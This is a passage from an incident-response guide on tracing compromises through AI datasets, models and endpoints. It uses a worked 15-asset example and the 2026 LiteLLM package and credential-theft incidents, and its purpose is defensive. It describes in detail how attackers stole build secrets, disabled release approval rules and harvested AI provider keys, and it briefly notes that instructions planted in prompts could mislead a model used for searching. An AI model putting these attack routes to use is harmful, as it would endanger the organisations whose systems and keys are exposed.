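| Holds credentials for | From the holder to the system that the key opens | From issue of the key until its revocation |

The direction in which responders should follow a "reads" link can depend on the kind of effect they are looking for. An altered file can mislead a service that reads it, but a compromised service can leak the file. Responders looking for theft as well as alteration need to follow these links both ways.

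The procedure can be stated exactly. Let *c*(*v*) be the earliest time at which the compromise could have reached asset *v*. Set it to the opening of the exposure window for each starting point, and to infinity for every other asset. Then examine each link from an asset *u* to an asset *v*:

- If the link was in use at a single time *t*, it counts when *t* ≥ *c*(*u*). The compromise could then have reached *v* at time *t*.
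- If the link was in use from time *a* to time *b*, it counts when *b* ≥ *c*(*u*). The compromise could then have reached *v* at *a* or *c*(*u*), whichever is later.
- If the new time is earlier than the current *c*(*v*), replace *c*(*v*) and check the links out of *v* again.

The search ends when no value changes. If an asset's value is still infinity, no known link could have carried the compromise to it, but the team can clear the asset only if the records of its links are complete.

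*Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (Bilò, Bosek and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient way to update these arrival times as new links are found. A new link can make an arrival time earlier but never later. For *n* assets and *m* links, the total work grows roughly as *n* + *m* log *m*, so a computer could handle millions of links. The slow part of a real investigation is finding and dating the links.

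Their algorithm also keeps any link that was in use too early to count, and checks it again if the source turns out to have been compromised earlier than first thought. Responders should likewise keep a list of the links they have rejected, with the dates they relied on.

Some links in AI systems are easy to overlook. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a merged model inherits from every model that went into it, and that a compressed copy may have the same name as the original. It also counts release rules as part of a model's lineage. An intruder who changed the score a model must reach before release could put a different model into service without touching any training data.

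In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, contained more than a thousand confirmed items of child sexual abuse material. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to the models built from it.

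### An example with 15 assets

A hypothetical company keeps datasets D1, D2 and D3 in one storage bucket. On 12 May, a routine check finds that D1's digest has changed since the previous check on 30 April. The bucket's log shows that someone used a stolen token to alter D1 on 4 May, and the token could also write to D2 and D3.

The company trained model M1 on D1 on 2 May, M2 on D1 on 6 May and M3 on D2 on 7 May. It has no record of what went into M4. Engineers fine-tuned M2 to make M2a and M2b, and compressed M4 to make M4q. Customers' software reaches the models at addresses called endpoints. E1 serves M1, E2 serves M2a, E3 serves M2b, E4 serves M3 and E5 serves M4q. There are 15 assets, not counting the token and the bucket.

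At first, the team knows only that D1 has changed and that the token could reach the whole bucket. D1 is affected. The other two datasets are exposed, as is everything built from any of the three since 30 April, for a total of 11 exposed assets. The status of M4, M4q and E5 is unknown.

The team then compares digests. D2 and D3 still match the copies from 30 April, so the team clears both of alteration. The log shows no writes to D2 after the training run on 7 May, so M3 was trained on the same data, and the team clears M3 and its endpoint E4 too. The matching digest alone would not clear M3, because an intruder could have changed D2 before the run and restored it afterwards.

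Finally, the team checks the dates. For D1, *c* is 4 May. M1 read D1 on 2 May, so the team discounts that link and clears M1 and E1. M2 read D1 on 6 May, so the compromise could have reached M2 and then M2a, M2b and their endpoints.

| Assets | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The intruder altered it on 4 May | Affected |
| M2 | Trained on D1 on 6 May | Exposed |
| M2a, M2b | Fine-tuned from M2 | Exposed |
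| E2, E3 | Serve M2a and M2b | Exposed |
| M4, M4q, E5 | No record of M4's training data | Unknown |
| D2, D3 | Digests unchanged | Cleared |
| M1, E1 | M1 trained on D1 before the alteration | Cleared |
| M3, E4 | M3 trained on unaltered D2 | Cleared |

These statuses cover alteration only. If the token could also read the bucket, all three datasets need a separate status for copying.

M2 has no endpoint of its own, but two of the live services depend on it. If the team had looked only for services running a model trained directly on D1, it would have found E1, which is cleared, and missed E2 and E3. The most useful next task is to find out what went into M4, since the answer would probably settle the status of three assets. A forgotten job log or an invoice for computing time might be enough to show this.

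Now suppose someone finds a backup from 1 May in which D1 already contains planted records. M1 trained on D1 the following day, so M1 and E1 become exposed.

| Stage | Affected | Exposed | Unknown | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| After comparing digests | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| After dating the alteration to 4 May | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| After correcting the date to 1 May | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

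The last row assumes that the log is incomplete only for the days before 4 May. If the whole log is unreliable, the team can no longer rule out a temporary change to D2, and M3 and E4 lose their cleared status as well.

Checking dates removes only two assets here, but it would remove many more at a company with years of old models, most of which would predate the attack. The saving depends on the start date. If the date is too early, the team examines some assets unnecessarily. If it is too late, the team wrongly rejects every link used between the real start of the attack and that date, and clears everything downstream of those links. Customers would then keep using E1 with the company's assurance that it was safe.

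The window should therefore start at the last evidence that the asset was sound, and the start should move later only when a complete log justifies it. A better safeguard is to record the digest of the data that each training run reads. If the team had had that digest for M1, it could have compared it with the digest of the 30 April copy without relying on a date.

### Searching for indicators and deciding when to stop

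Following links finds only assets that the records connect, but searching for indicators can also find assets that nobody knew were connected, such as an unregistered copy of D1 on a laptop. For an attack on an AI system, the indicators include the digests of altered files, distinctive phrases from planted records, trigger phrases, and the accounts and network addresses that the intruder used. Once the team has ruled out a false alarm, an unexpected match gives them a new starting point. It also means that a link is missing from the graph, so they should check what else used the same route.

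Text is harder to search for than files because an attacker can reword a malicious prompt. The Isle of Man centre suggests that organisations which cannot store full prompts keep a digest of each one, along with the time, user and model. A responder can use the digests to find exact copies of a known prompt, but changing one word produces a different digest. Language models can help find reworded versions, though an instruction planted in a prompt could mislead the model doing the search. CoSAI warns that attackers may target AI forensic tools too, and recommends safeguards such as isolated environments.

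A round is complete when the team has followed all links from every affected, exposed or unknown asset, and has searched every available log and store for every indicator on the current list. The team can stop widening the search when a complete round produces no new asset, no new indicator and no earlier start date. It can stop even if some assets are still changing from exposed to cleared. It can also stop if some assets remain unknown, provided the list states which record is missing and why the team cannot obtain it.

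CISA treats containment as successful when no new signs of compromise appear. This test is weak on its own, because a team that stops looking will also find no new signs. Requiring a complete round makes it stricter. Even then, a stable list can omit affected assets if the records lack a link to them and the intruder left no recognisable trace.

The list also cannot be stable while an intruder still has access, because the intruder can create new links after the team has checked the old ones. The team should therefore run at least one complete round after containment. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of repair, with explicit criteria for ending it. If new activity appears during that period, the team resumes the search from the new evidence.

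### Starting wide or starting narrow

A team can start by listing everything the attacker might have reached and remove assets as evidence rules them out, or start with the assets known to be affected and add others as it finds them. CISA describes the dilemma behind this choice, which is that defenders need to identify as much of the intruder's activity as possible before they act, but the intruder may remain in the network while they investigate.

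The main argument for starting wide is that the team can still find affected assets when records are missing. In the 15-asset example, a narrow search along recorded links from D1 would find M2, its two fine-tunes and their endpoints, but not M4, M4q or E5. The final list would look complete but omit these three possibly poisoned assets. A narrow start also encourages piecemeal repair, in which the team blocks one address or account and the intruder moves to another. The advisory from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and its partners calls this playing "whack-a-mole".

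A wide list can become unmanageable, though. King and colleagues found that graphs of network activity tend to grow very large, often because a few links connect almost everything. On Linux, for example, the login program reads and writes a shared file, which makes each login session appear to depend on all earlier ones. BackTracker ignores that file by default. In an AI system, a shared package cache could have the same effect. King and colleagues acknowledge that such filtering can hide real steps in an attack, so responders should lower the priority of assets connected only by these links rather than remove them from the list.

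It is usually better to start wide when listing assets and preserving evidence, and narrow when taking disruptive action. Adding a model to a list takes almost no effort, and suspending log deletion across the company takes little. Withdrawing a model from customers or retraining it can be very expensive, so the team should normally wait for stronger evidence before doing either, unless the possible harm is severe. Starting narrow on everything is reasonable when the logs are complete and the compromised asset has few links, such as a test model that never left one isolated machine.

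There are several signs that a team has started too narrowly:

- New affected assets keep turning up through indicator searches or customer complaints, and not through the links the team is following.
- The start date moves earlier with each round.
- The intruder returns after containment.

The team can also tell that it started with too wide a list if it clears hundreds of assets without finding another affected one, or if it still can't say which assets to examine first after a day's work. It should then look for a single link that put most of the assets on the list, and check whether that link was ever usable. For instance, a token might appear to open 200 datasets when a network rule blocked it from all but three.

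### What responders can deliver in the first hour, day and week

Managers, customers and regulators will ask for the list long before it is stable. The team should give them a scope statement, which is a dated, versioned list of assets that gives each asset's status and the evidence for it, and names the person who approved the list. The timetable below is a judgement about what is realistic for an organisation that keeps the records described earlier.

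| Time | Work completed | Result in the 15-asset example |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Starting point, provisional window, holds on log deletion, one containment measure and a list of everything within reach | 1 affected, 11 exposed, 3 unknown |
| First day | Copies of short-lived evidence, digest comparisons, dates for the main links and a first search for indicators | 1 affected, 5 exposed, 3 unknown, 6 cleared |
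| First week | A complete round after containment that adds nothing, and a search for the missing records | M2 and its fine-tunes tested; M4's training data identified, or a reason why it cannot be |

The first-hour list is good enough for deciding what to protect, but not for telling customers that they are safe. Some organisations must report almost as quickly. For example, CISA requires US federal civilian agencies to notify it within one hour of determining that an incident has occurred. Such a report should describe the scope as provisional and give the time of the next update. CISA also expects later updates to cover changes in scope, the timeline, new indicators and the estimated time until containment.

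By the end of the first day, the team can usually tell the owners of models and services whether their assets are on the list. Digest comparisons may take longer if the datasets are very large, in which case the team should start with the datasets that feed live models. The team should also tell the owners of cleared assets which date the decision depends on, since a correction like the one for D1 could put those assets back on the list.

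An organisation that holds most of the evidence itself can reasonably aim for a stable list within the first week. Without training-run records, the work could take weeks, because someone has to reconstruct each model's history from job logs and interviews. The team should publish the scope statement without waiting for this, listing those models as unknown, and their owners can decide whether to keep them in service in the meantime.

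## Tracing a compromised software package through AI systems

AI systems rely on many open-source packages, and a malicious release of one can reach a build pipeline, a live service and a developer's laptop on the same morning. The search procedure in the previous section still applies, with the package version as the starting point. For each machine, responders need to find out whether it ever held the malicious version and whether the malicious code ran. The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from applications to AI model providers, shows how easily they can get either answer wrong.

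### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the Python Package Index (PyPI) on 24 March, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI is the public store from which Python's standard installer, pip, downloads packages. The malicious code collected passwords, cloud keys and other credentials, and sent them to a web domain resembling LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM's public source code never contained it, because the attackers appear to have bypassed the normal release process.

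Checking the package's digests would not have exposed the attack. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers published the package with legitimate credentials, so its files matched the digests listed on PyPI.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got those credentials through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that it ran in its build pipeline. Attackers had published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses that contributed: LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, every build step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases.

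The exact route is less certain. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that LiteLLM's build logs showed a clean version of Trivy in every run sampled between 19 and 24 March. It suggests that a developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious version from somewhere else. Accounts also differ on which build service leaked the credentials. Snyk names GitHub Actions, whereas Dholakia and Jaff say that everything ran on CircleCI. A company that installed LiteLLM needs to check whether it ran the malicious version of Trivy itself, but it does not need to settle these questions.

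LiteLLM listed who might be affected:

- Anyone who installed or upgraded it with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC on 24 March
- Anyone who installed it without specifying a version and received 1.82.7 or 1.82.8
- Anyone who built a Docker image during that period with an unspecified version
- Anyone whose other software pulled it in as an unpinned dependency, meaning one with no fixed version

It also listed who was not affected: users of LiteLLM Cloud, users of the official Docker image, anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier throughout the period, and anyone who installed from the source code on GitHub.

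Each of these exclusions applies to one copy of LiteLLM, not a whole organisation. A company could run the official image in production while a data scientist's laptop had version 1.82.8 installed. The exclusions also apply only to this incident. In October 2026, a malicious version 1.107.0 reached LiteLLM's container registries as well as PyPI, so using an official image does not always clear a system.

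Stronger evidence is available for some older releases. LiteLLM published digests for 20 PyPI releases and 20 Docker images after comparing each with its source code and scanning it for known traces of the attack. A responder who still has the installed package file can compare its digest with that list.

### When the malicious code ran

The malicious code started differently in the two LiteLLM versions. In 1.82.7, the attackers put it in the file for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran when a program imported that module. In 1.82.8, they kept this code and added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python processes `.pth` files whenever it starts, and runs any line in them that begins with an import command. Boost Security notes that the only way to avoid this is to start Python with the `-S` option.

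A team that had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 therefore could not treat a machine as unaffected just because the team's code never imported the package. Running an unrelated script in the same Python environment (a copy of Python with its own set of packages) was enough to trigger the malicious code. Opening a notebook or letting a code editor check a file could also trigger it by starting Python there.

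Sources disagree about what triggered the malicious code. The official advisory, reproduced in full in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), says that importing any module from the package ran the code. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Boost Security say that in 1.82.7 only the proxy module triggered it, which fits where the code was. For 1.82.8, Snyk says that the code could run during installation, whereas Boost Security says that it ran in every later Python process. The difference matters only in cases such as a container image that was built but never started. Responders should treat such an image as though the code had run during the build, unless they can show otherwise.

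Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) recommends separating machines that only held the package from those where it probably ran, and not assuming any machine is safe without proof. In the terms used here, any environment that held either version is affected, because its files included the attackers' code. The credentials and data that the code could have read are exposed. For version 1.82.7, responders can clear those credentials and data by showing that no program loaded the proxy module. To investigate, they can run the same application with the clean version 1.82.6 and list the modules that Python loads. They should also search the code for imports, because a single run may not use every feature.

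Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) describes a later attack on the French AI company. A malicious version 2.4.6 of its Python package, `mistralai`, was on PyPI for about three hours on 12 May. The trigger was narrower, because the code ran only when a program imported the package, and only on Linux. The attackers also published malicious JavaScript packages under Mistral's name, but these could not run because they referred to a file that did not exist.

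| Release | What started the malicious code | Can a team clear a machine by proving it never imported the package? |
|---|---|---|
| litellm 1.82.7 | Importing the proxy module | Yes |
| litellm 1.82.8 | Importing the proxy module, or starting Python in that environment | No |
| mistralai 2.4.6 | Importing the package on Linux | Yes |
| Mistral's JavaScript packages | Nothing, because a file was missing | The code could not run in any case |

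LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral attack is a good example of how to explain why a system is unaffected. LiteLLM said it was not affected because it neither installs nor imports `mistralai`, and instead sends requests directly to Mistral's service over the web. Not importing the package would have been enough to avoid this attack, but not installing it would also have protected LiteLLM from a startup file like the one in 1.82.8.

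The statement covers only LiteLLM's own software. A user might have installed `mistralai` in the same environment for another program, and LiteLLM told anyone who had installed version 2.4.6 this way to follow Mistral's guidance.

### Where to look for the package

The engineer who reported the LiteLLM attack to PyPI had not knowingly installed the malicious version 1.82.8. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* records that the code editor Cursor started a plugin on the engineer's laptop at 10:58, six minutes after that version was uploaded. The plugin depended on LiteLLM, so an installer called uv downloaded the newest version. A bug in the malicious code then made it start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop.

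The engineer's own project used LiteLLM 1.70.4, so checking the version there would have found nothing wrong. The AI assistant Claude Code at first attributed the processes to ordinary developer tools, and took almost half an hour to trace them to LiteLLM. Even after the engineer had deleted the malicious files, reopening the editor made the package run again.

A search therefore has to cover more than the applications a company deliberately built with LiteLLM.

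| Place | What to look for | How a search can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Lock files, which fix the exact version of each dependency | Either version, in the current file or an earlier revision | Someone updated the file twice on 24 March |
| Build logs | Installation of either version | The log has expired or does not give a version |
| Container images | Either version in any layer of the image | A later layer hides or replaces the package |
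| Caches and private mirrors | Saved package files and `litellm_init.pth` | A rebuilt machine installs the saved copy again |
| Notebooks | Installation commands and the environment behind each notebook | The hosted machine no longer exists |
| Laptops | Every Python environment, including those that editors and plugins create | The check covers only the main environment |
| Indirect dependencies | Packages that require LiteLLM | The team does not know that it uses LiteLLM |

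Lock files are often the quickest way to show that a project was not affected. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that, in the company's own audit, lock files fully protected the repositories that used them. Responders still have to confirm that the build used the lock file and that nobody updated it while the malicious versions were available. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) warns that the output of `pip freeze`, which some teams treat as a lock file, lists versions but no digests.

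A lock file protects only the project that uses it. If that project is a library, people who install it get whatever dependency versions its published requirements allow. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Packages that depended on those would add to the total.

Snyk lists the agent framework CrewAI and the experiment tracker MLflow among the projects that moved to exclude the malicious versions that day. An infected MLflow environment would be a particular problem for responders, because the attackers might have access to the training-run records needed to trace models.

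LiteLLM suggests running `pip show litellm`, which shows the version currently installed in one environment. It also provides a command to find `litellm_init.pth`, but the command searches only one folder, used by one version of Python. Searching the whole disk for that file would still miss version 1.82.7, which never contained it.

A machine that has since upgraded to the clean version 1.83.0 could pass both checks even though the malicious code had run. The compromised package's own list of files included `litellm_init.pth`, and pip deletes the files on that list when it replaces a version. The code also tried to install a backdoor at `~/.config/sysmon/sysmon.py`, which an upgrade would leave in place. Finding that file is strong evidence of an attack, but its absence doesn't show that the credentials are safe, because the code may have sent them before failing to install the backdoor.

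For laptops, fryz (2026) wrote a more thorough script that searches a whole Mac for installed copies of LiteLLM, including those in unfamiliar environments. LiteLLM's report does not include this script. It looks for ordinary folders, so it can miss a package inside a container image or compressed file, or one that somebody has since removed.

### Errors in the build-log search

LiteLLM's report includes two other scripts by fryz, who originally wrote them for one company, Arthur AI. They search the logs of GitHub Actions and GitLab, which build and test software automatically. For a company with hundreds of repositories, this is much faster than opening each log by hand. However, the published code has three errors that can make an affected job look clean.

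The first error is that the search window ends too early. By default, both scripts examine jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC on the day someone runs them. LiteLLM tells users to adjust the window to cover 24 March, but if they change only the date, the search will still stop at 12:44. LiteLLM's own advice covers installations until 16:00, so the scripts would miss a job that started at 13:00 and installed version 1.82.8.

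The scripts can also wrongly clear a job when its log is missing. If GitHub denies access to a log, cannot find it or no longer has it, the GitHub script replaces it with empty text. The GitLab script does the same in the first two cases. The next step discards the job, just as it discards a job whose log contains no match. If no other job matches, the script prints "No matches found" without mentioning the logs it failed to read. Other errors, such as a timeout, produce a warning, but the final count omits those jobs too.

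The third error is in the search pattern, `litellm[=\-](\d+\.\d+\.\d+)`, which matches the package's name followed by a single equals sign or hyphen and a version number. Python tools usually write an exact version with two equals signs, which the pattern does not match.

| Text in the log | Where it might appear | Does the script find it? |
|---|---|---|
| `Downloading litellm-1.82.7-py3-none-any.whl` | pip's download messages | Yes |
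| `Successfully installed litellm-1.82.7` | pip's final message | Yes |
| `litellm==1.82.7` | A requirements list, or uv's list of installed packages | No |
| `Downloading litellm (14.9MiB)` | uv's download messages | No |

The script should therefore work on most ordinary pip logs, but can miss installations made with uv. FutureSearch counted 32,464 downloads of 1.82.8 in the first 46 minutes, of which uv made 8,901, or 27%. The last line in the table comes from the engineer's laptop, where the log recorded the size of the download but not its version, so no search for a version number could have found it.

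Suppose a company ran 100 jobs that installed Python packages between 10:39 and 16:00, and 60 of them started before 12:44. Of those 60 jobs, 10 have expired logs, another 15 used uv, and the remaining 35 used pip. If the script finds nothing, it has usefully checked only those 35. Whether the other 65 were affected is unknown, but a manager who reads "No matches found" would probably think all 100 were clear.

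The scripts also leave out some jobs before reading any logs. The GitHub script selects workflows by creation date, so it misses an older workflow that someone reran on 24 March. The GitLab script ignores archived projects and treats a project it lacks permission to read as having no jobs.

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The search should cover at least 10:39 to 16:00 on 24 March and include older workflows that ran again that day. It should also count unreadable logs separately and list those jobs as unknown. A broader pattern, such as `litellm\D{0,10}1\.82\.[78]\b`, allows up to ten non-digit characters between the name and the version, so it finds both `litellm-1.82.7` and `litellm==1.82.7`. It will also flag harmless lines, such as a rule excluding 1.82.7, but a person can quickly dismiss those.

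If a log shows that uv installed LiteLLM but not which version, responders can infer the likely version from the installation time and the project's version rules. An unpinned installation at 11:30 would probably have received 1.82.8, so responders should treat everything it could reach as exposed until other evidence shows otherwise.

They should also test any search on a known example before relying on it. Mistral AI's command for searching lock files, for instance, requires the package's name and version to be on the same line, but `Pipfile.lock`, one of the files it covers, normally puts them on separate lines. Running the command on a test file containing version 2.4.6 would quickly reveal the problem.

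Even a corrected search of one day's logs can miss later infections. A build service may cache installed packages and reuse them in a later job, which then runs the malicious version without downloading it. Responders should check when each cache was created and identify later jobs that used any cache from the affected period.

### How long the malicious versions were available

Published accounts differ widely on how long people could download the malicious versions. PyPI ended the main exposure by quarantining LiteLLM, which stopped normal installations.

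| Source | Start of quarantine (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Not given | About 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
| PyPI | About 13:11, counting from 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | About 13:38 | About 3 hours |

The shorter figures are almost certainly wrong. According to FutureSearch's own record, the engineer downloaded 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58 to confirm it was still available, then emailed PyPI's security team. PyPI says it received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if counted from the upload of version 1.82.7. PyPI carried out the quarantine itself, so its figure of about two and a half hours is the best available.

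Download counts support this. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its 46-minute window, while HiddenLayer counted 119,139 over the whole period, consistent with PyPI's figure of more than 119,000. About 60% of the downloads therefore came after FutureSearch thought the exposure had ended. One build system can download a package many times, so the number of downloads is not the number of infected machines, but a team that searched only the first 46 minutes could have missed most of its installations.

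By default, the build-log search ends at 12:44, which is also about 27 minutes too early according to PyPI's timing. It is safer to search until 16:00, as LiteLLM advises. Dholakia and Jaff say LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the malicious versions by then, although copies could remain in caches and private mirrors.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (August 2026) put the start of the wider attack at 19 March rather than 24 March. It examined records of data that the attackers appear to have collected, and found activity before 24 March for 95% of the 2,188 organisations in them. The earliest record was from 18:05 UTC on 19 March, 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy version was released.

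SOCRadar still reports that the LiteLLM packages were available for 40 minutes, so the records do not change that period, although SOCRadar presents them as overturning the timeline of the attack. Most of these organisations were probably first exposed through Trivy, and reports grouped the two attacks together. The records show possible exposure, not confirmed theft or use of credentials.

A company that finds no trace of LiteLLM should still search for Trivy from 17:43 UTC on 19 March onward, when the attackers began replacing its files. Datadog lists Docker images of Trivy 0.69.4 to 0.69.6 as malicious, along with many versions of two add-ons that run Trivy in GitHub Actions. The attackers pointed existing version labels for these add-ons to different code, so a build file may look the same as it did before the attack. Responders need the build log or another record of the exact code the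 job downloaded.

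## Tracing stolen credentials through connected systems

After a malicious package is removed, the attacker still has any passwords and keys it sent them. These may give access to systems that never held the package, so responders have to trace each credential to every system it could open. LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October 2026, seven months after the first, because it had left one leaked key unrevoked. It later published an unusually detailed account of how the attackers moved from that key to its release pipeline.

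### Why AI systems hold so many keys

An AI system does much of its work by calling other systems, and usually needs a credential for each. A gateway such as LiteLLM stores an organisation's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and other providers in one database. One compromised gateway server therefore exposes the keys to every model account behind it, as Park (2026) points out in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a Korean summary of the October attack. A coding agent needs access to repositories, and a sales agent may need access to email and the customer database. A training job typically holds keys to cloud storage, a model hub and an experiment tracker.

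Suppliers also hold copies of their customers' credentials. Heaton (2026), in *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys*, counted six suppliers that told customers about leaked secrets between 14 and 21 October 2026. At one of them, the hosting platform Zeabur, an intruder read about 3.2 million environment variables, the settings where most applications keep their keys and database passwords. These belonged to 321,810 accounts. Another host, Railway, believes its attackers were after keys to AI providers. A thief can easily profit from such keys by running expensive models at the owner's expense.

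Most of these credentials are tokens. A service usually accepts a token from anyone who presents it, without checking who that is. The token's permission scope is the set of actions and data it allows, such as reading one repository or administering all of them. (This is a different use of "scope" from the scope of an incident.)

Delegated access lets an application act for a user in another service. Under OAuth, the usual standard for this, the user approves a list of permissions and the service gives the application a token. The application never receives the user's password, so changing the password may leave the token working. Many services issue a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which the application can exchange for new access tokens over weeks or months.

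Delegated access makes theft harder to trace because the logs show the user's name even when someone else is using the token. What the token can access also depends on the user's own rights. If a junior engineer and an administrator approve the same permissions for the same application, the administrator's token may give access to far more.

### From one compromised system to every system its keys open

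1. List every credential present on the compromised system or readable from it.
2. Work out what each credential could reach.
3. Check how each one was used, starting from the earliest time a thief could have taken it.
4. Treat every system reached as a new starting point, and repeat.
5. Revoke the credentials, then confirm that the revocation worked.

Responders often need to revoke the most powerful credentials before finishing the other steps. They should first save each token's details, as with any containment measure that destroys evidence.

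The targets of the malicious code in LiteLLM 1.107.0 make a good checklist for the first step. According to an analysis by the security firm Upwind, which Park summarises, the code collected saved browser passwords and cookies, SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines), command histories, cloud credentials, and the logins of AI tools such as Claude and Cursor. It also read the environment variables of every running program it could access, and requested the server's own temporary credentials from the cloud provider. A search of the disk could miss both. If the machine had the address of a LiteLLM database, the code copied the two tables that hold the provider keys.

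Logs can contain credentials too. In a separate incident in March 2026, LiteLLM reported that a fault had copied request headers, some with API keys in plain text, into spending logs and traces sent to monitoring systems. LiteLLM listed the fault's duration as unknown. Even if an intruder has reached only a monitoring system, responders should search it for keys before deciding that the incident went no further.

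Responders should query the service that issued a stolen token to find out what the token can access, since internal documentation often describes what someone intended it to do. Many services will return a token's owner and permissions on request. Responders should also check whether the token's holder could obtain other credentials. Permission to edit code may be enough if it covers the files that control automated builds, because a thief can add a step that sends out the build's secrets.

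The third step has to cover the period from when an attacker could first read the credential, which may be months before the first suspicious use. If a service's logs identify individual tokens, responders can search for the stolen one. Otherwise they have to search for the account and separate the thief's activity from the owner's, for example by looking for unfamiliar network addresses or requests made while the application was switched off. For a key issued by a model provider, an hourly breakdown of spending may be the only record of misuse.

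Responders should then check which other credentials were readable from each system the stolen credential could open, even if the logs contain no record of the thief entering that system.

### How a leaked key led to a malicious LiteLLM release

LiteLLM's root-cause report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), begins its account on 27 May 2026, when the company accidentally published a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents propose changes to code. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file's entry in the repository's history, and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

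Overwriting the entry could not delete copies that other people had already downloaded. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and took the token its agents used to access GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker that person's rights over every repository. GitHub had issued the token after the owner passed two-factor authentication, so it was also exempt from the repeat check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive actions.

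The attacker then added code to branches of internal repositories to make the automated build system send out its secrets. The secrets included two engineers' GitHub tokens and tokens for several other internal systems. The attacker searched those systems for more keys, mainly ones for AI model providers.

| Stolen credential | Where the attacker found it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform master key | A public repository | The platform and the GitHub token stored there |
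| Organisation owner's GitHub token | The Agent Platform | Every repository, its settings and its build system |
| Two engineers' GitHub tokens | The build system | Permission to start and approve a release |
| Tokens for other internal systems | The build system | Systems that the attacker searched for provider keys |

To publish a malicious version, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release repository fetch its code from somewhere else. The repository's approval rules blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch the rules off. A release also normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that requirement earlier in the week to speed up bug fixes, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then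 built, signed and published version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The signature was valid because it showed only which pipeline had produced the files.

Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the owner's token could also have removed the two-person rule. They think the attacker used several identities to make the audit logs look normal. A responder who searched those logs for unusual activity by one account might therefore have seen a routine release, started by one engineer and approved by a colleague. Asking both engineers whether they had taken those actions would have been a better test.

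The first known use of the master key was on 10 October, but anyone who copied it could have used it from 27 May. If LiteLLM had kept only 90 days of logs, a search on 21 October would have missed the first 57 days of that period.

LiteLLM had to correct its early account of the attack. According to Park, on the evening of 21 October it believed that the owner's token had come from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet, though it had not confirmed how the attacker first got in. Two days later the root-cause report traced the token to the Agent Platform and the key leaked in May. A team working from the first explanation would have searched the wrong system and probably chosen too late a start date. LiteLLM left the earlier text in place, with a link to the final account and a note that parts of the text were inaccurate or incomplete, so other organisations could see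 which of their decisions had relied on it.

### Exposure windows for people who installed version 1.107.0

LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00 UTC and had it removed from PyPI by 13:23. The container images took longer because, according to Jensen and Wang, the people with access to the Docker registry were asleep and colleagues had to wake them. Park gives separate times for each source:

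| Source | Available on 21 October (UTC) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39:51 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46:56 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46:56 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

A company that took the PyPI time as the end of the whole incident would miss almost an hour of Docker Hub downloads. If it fetched an image at 14:00, it needs to know which registry the image came from, because GitHub's copy was gone by then but Docker Hub's was still available. Customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were not affected.

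On both public registries, the attack affected the labels `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` and `v1.107.0`. A server set to use `latest` could have fetched the malicious image during a routine restart, with no change to its configuration. LiteLLM counted anyone who ran these images during the listed hours as affected, but an image downloaded at 14:10 would be just as dangerous if someone first started it the next day. Responders should search every machine that stores images for the malicious image's digest, which LiteLLM has made available.

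These times show when someone could have obtained the malicious version. A user's credentials are exposed from when the code first ran on the machine until the user revokes them. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the code ran whenever Python started. It encrypted what it collected and sent it to `litellm.dev`, a lookalike of LiteLLM's real address. Because of the encryption, a recording of network traffic can show that a machine contacted that address but not which keys it sent, so every credential readable from the machine counts as exposed.

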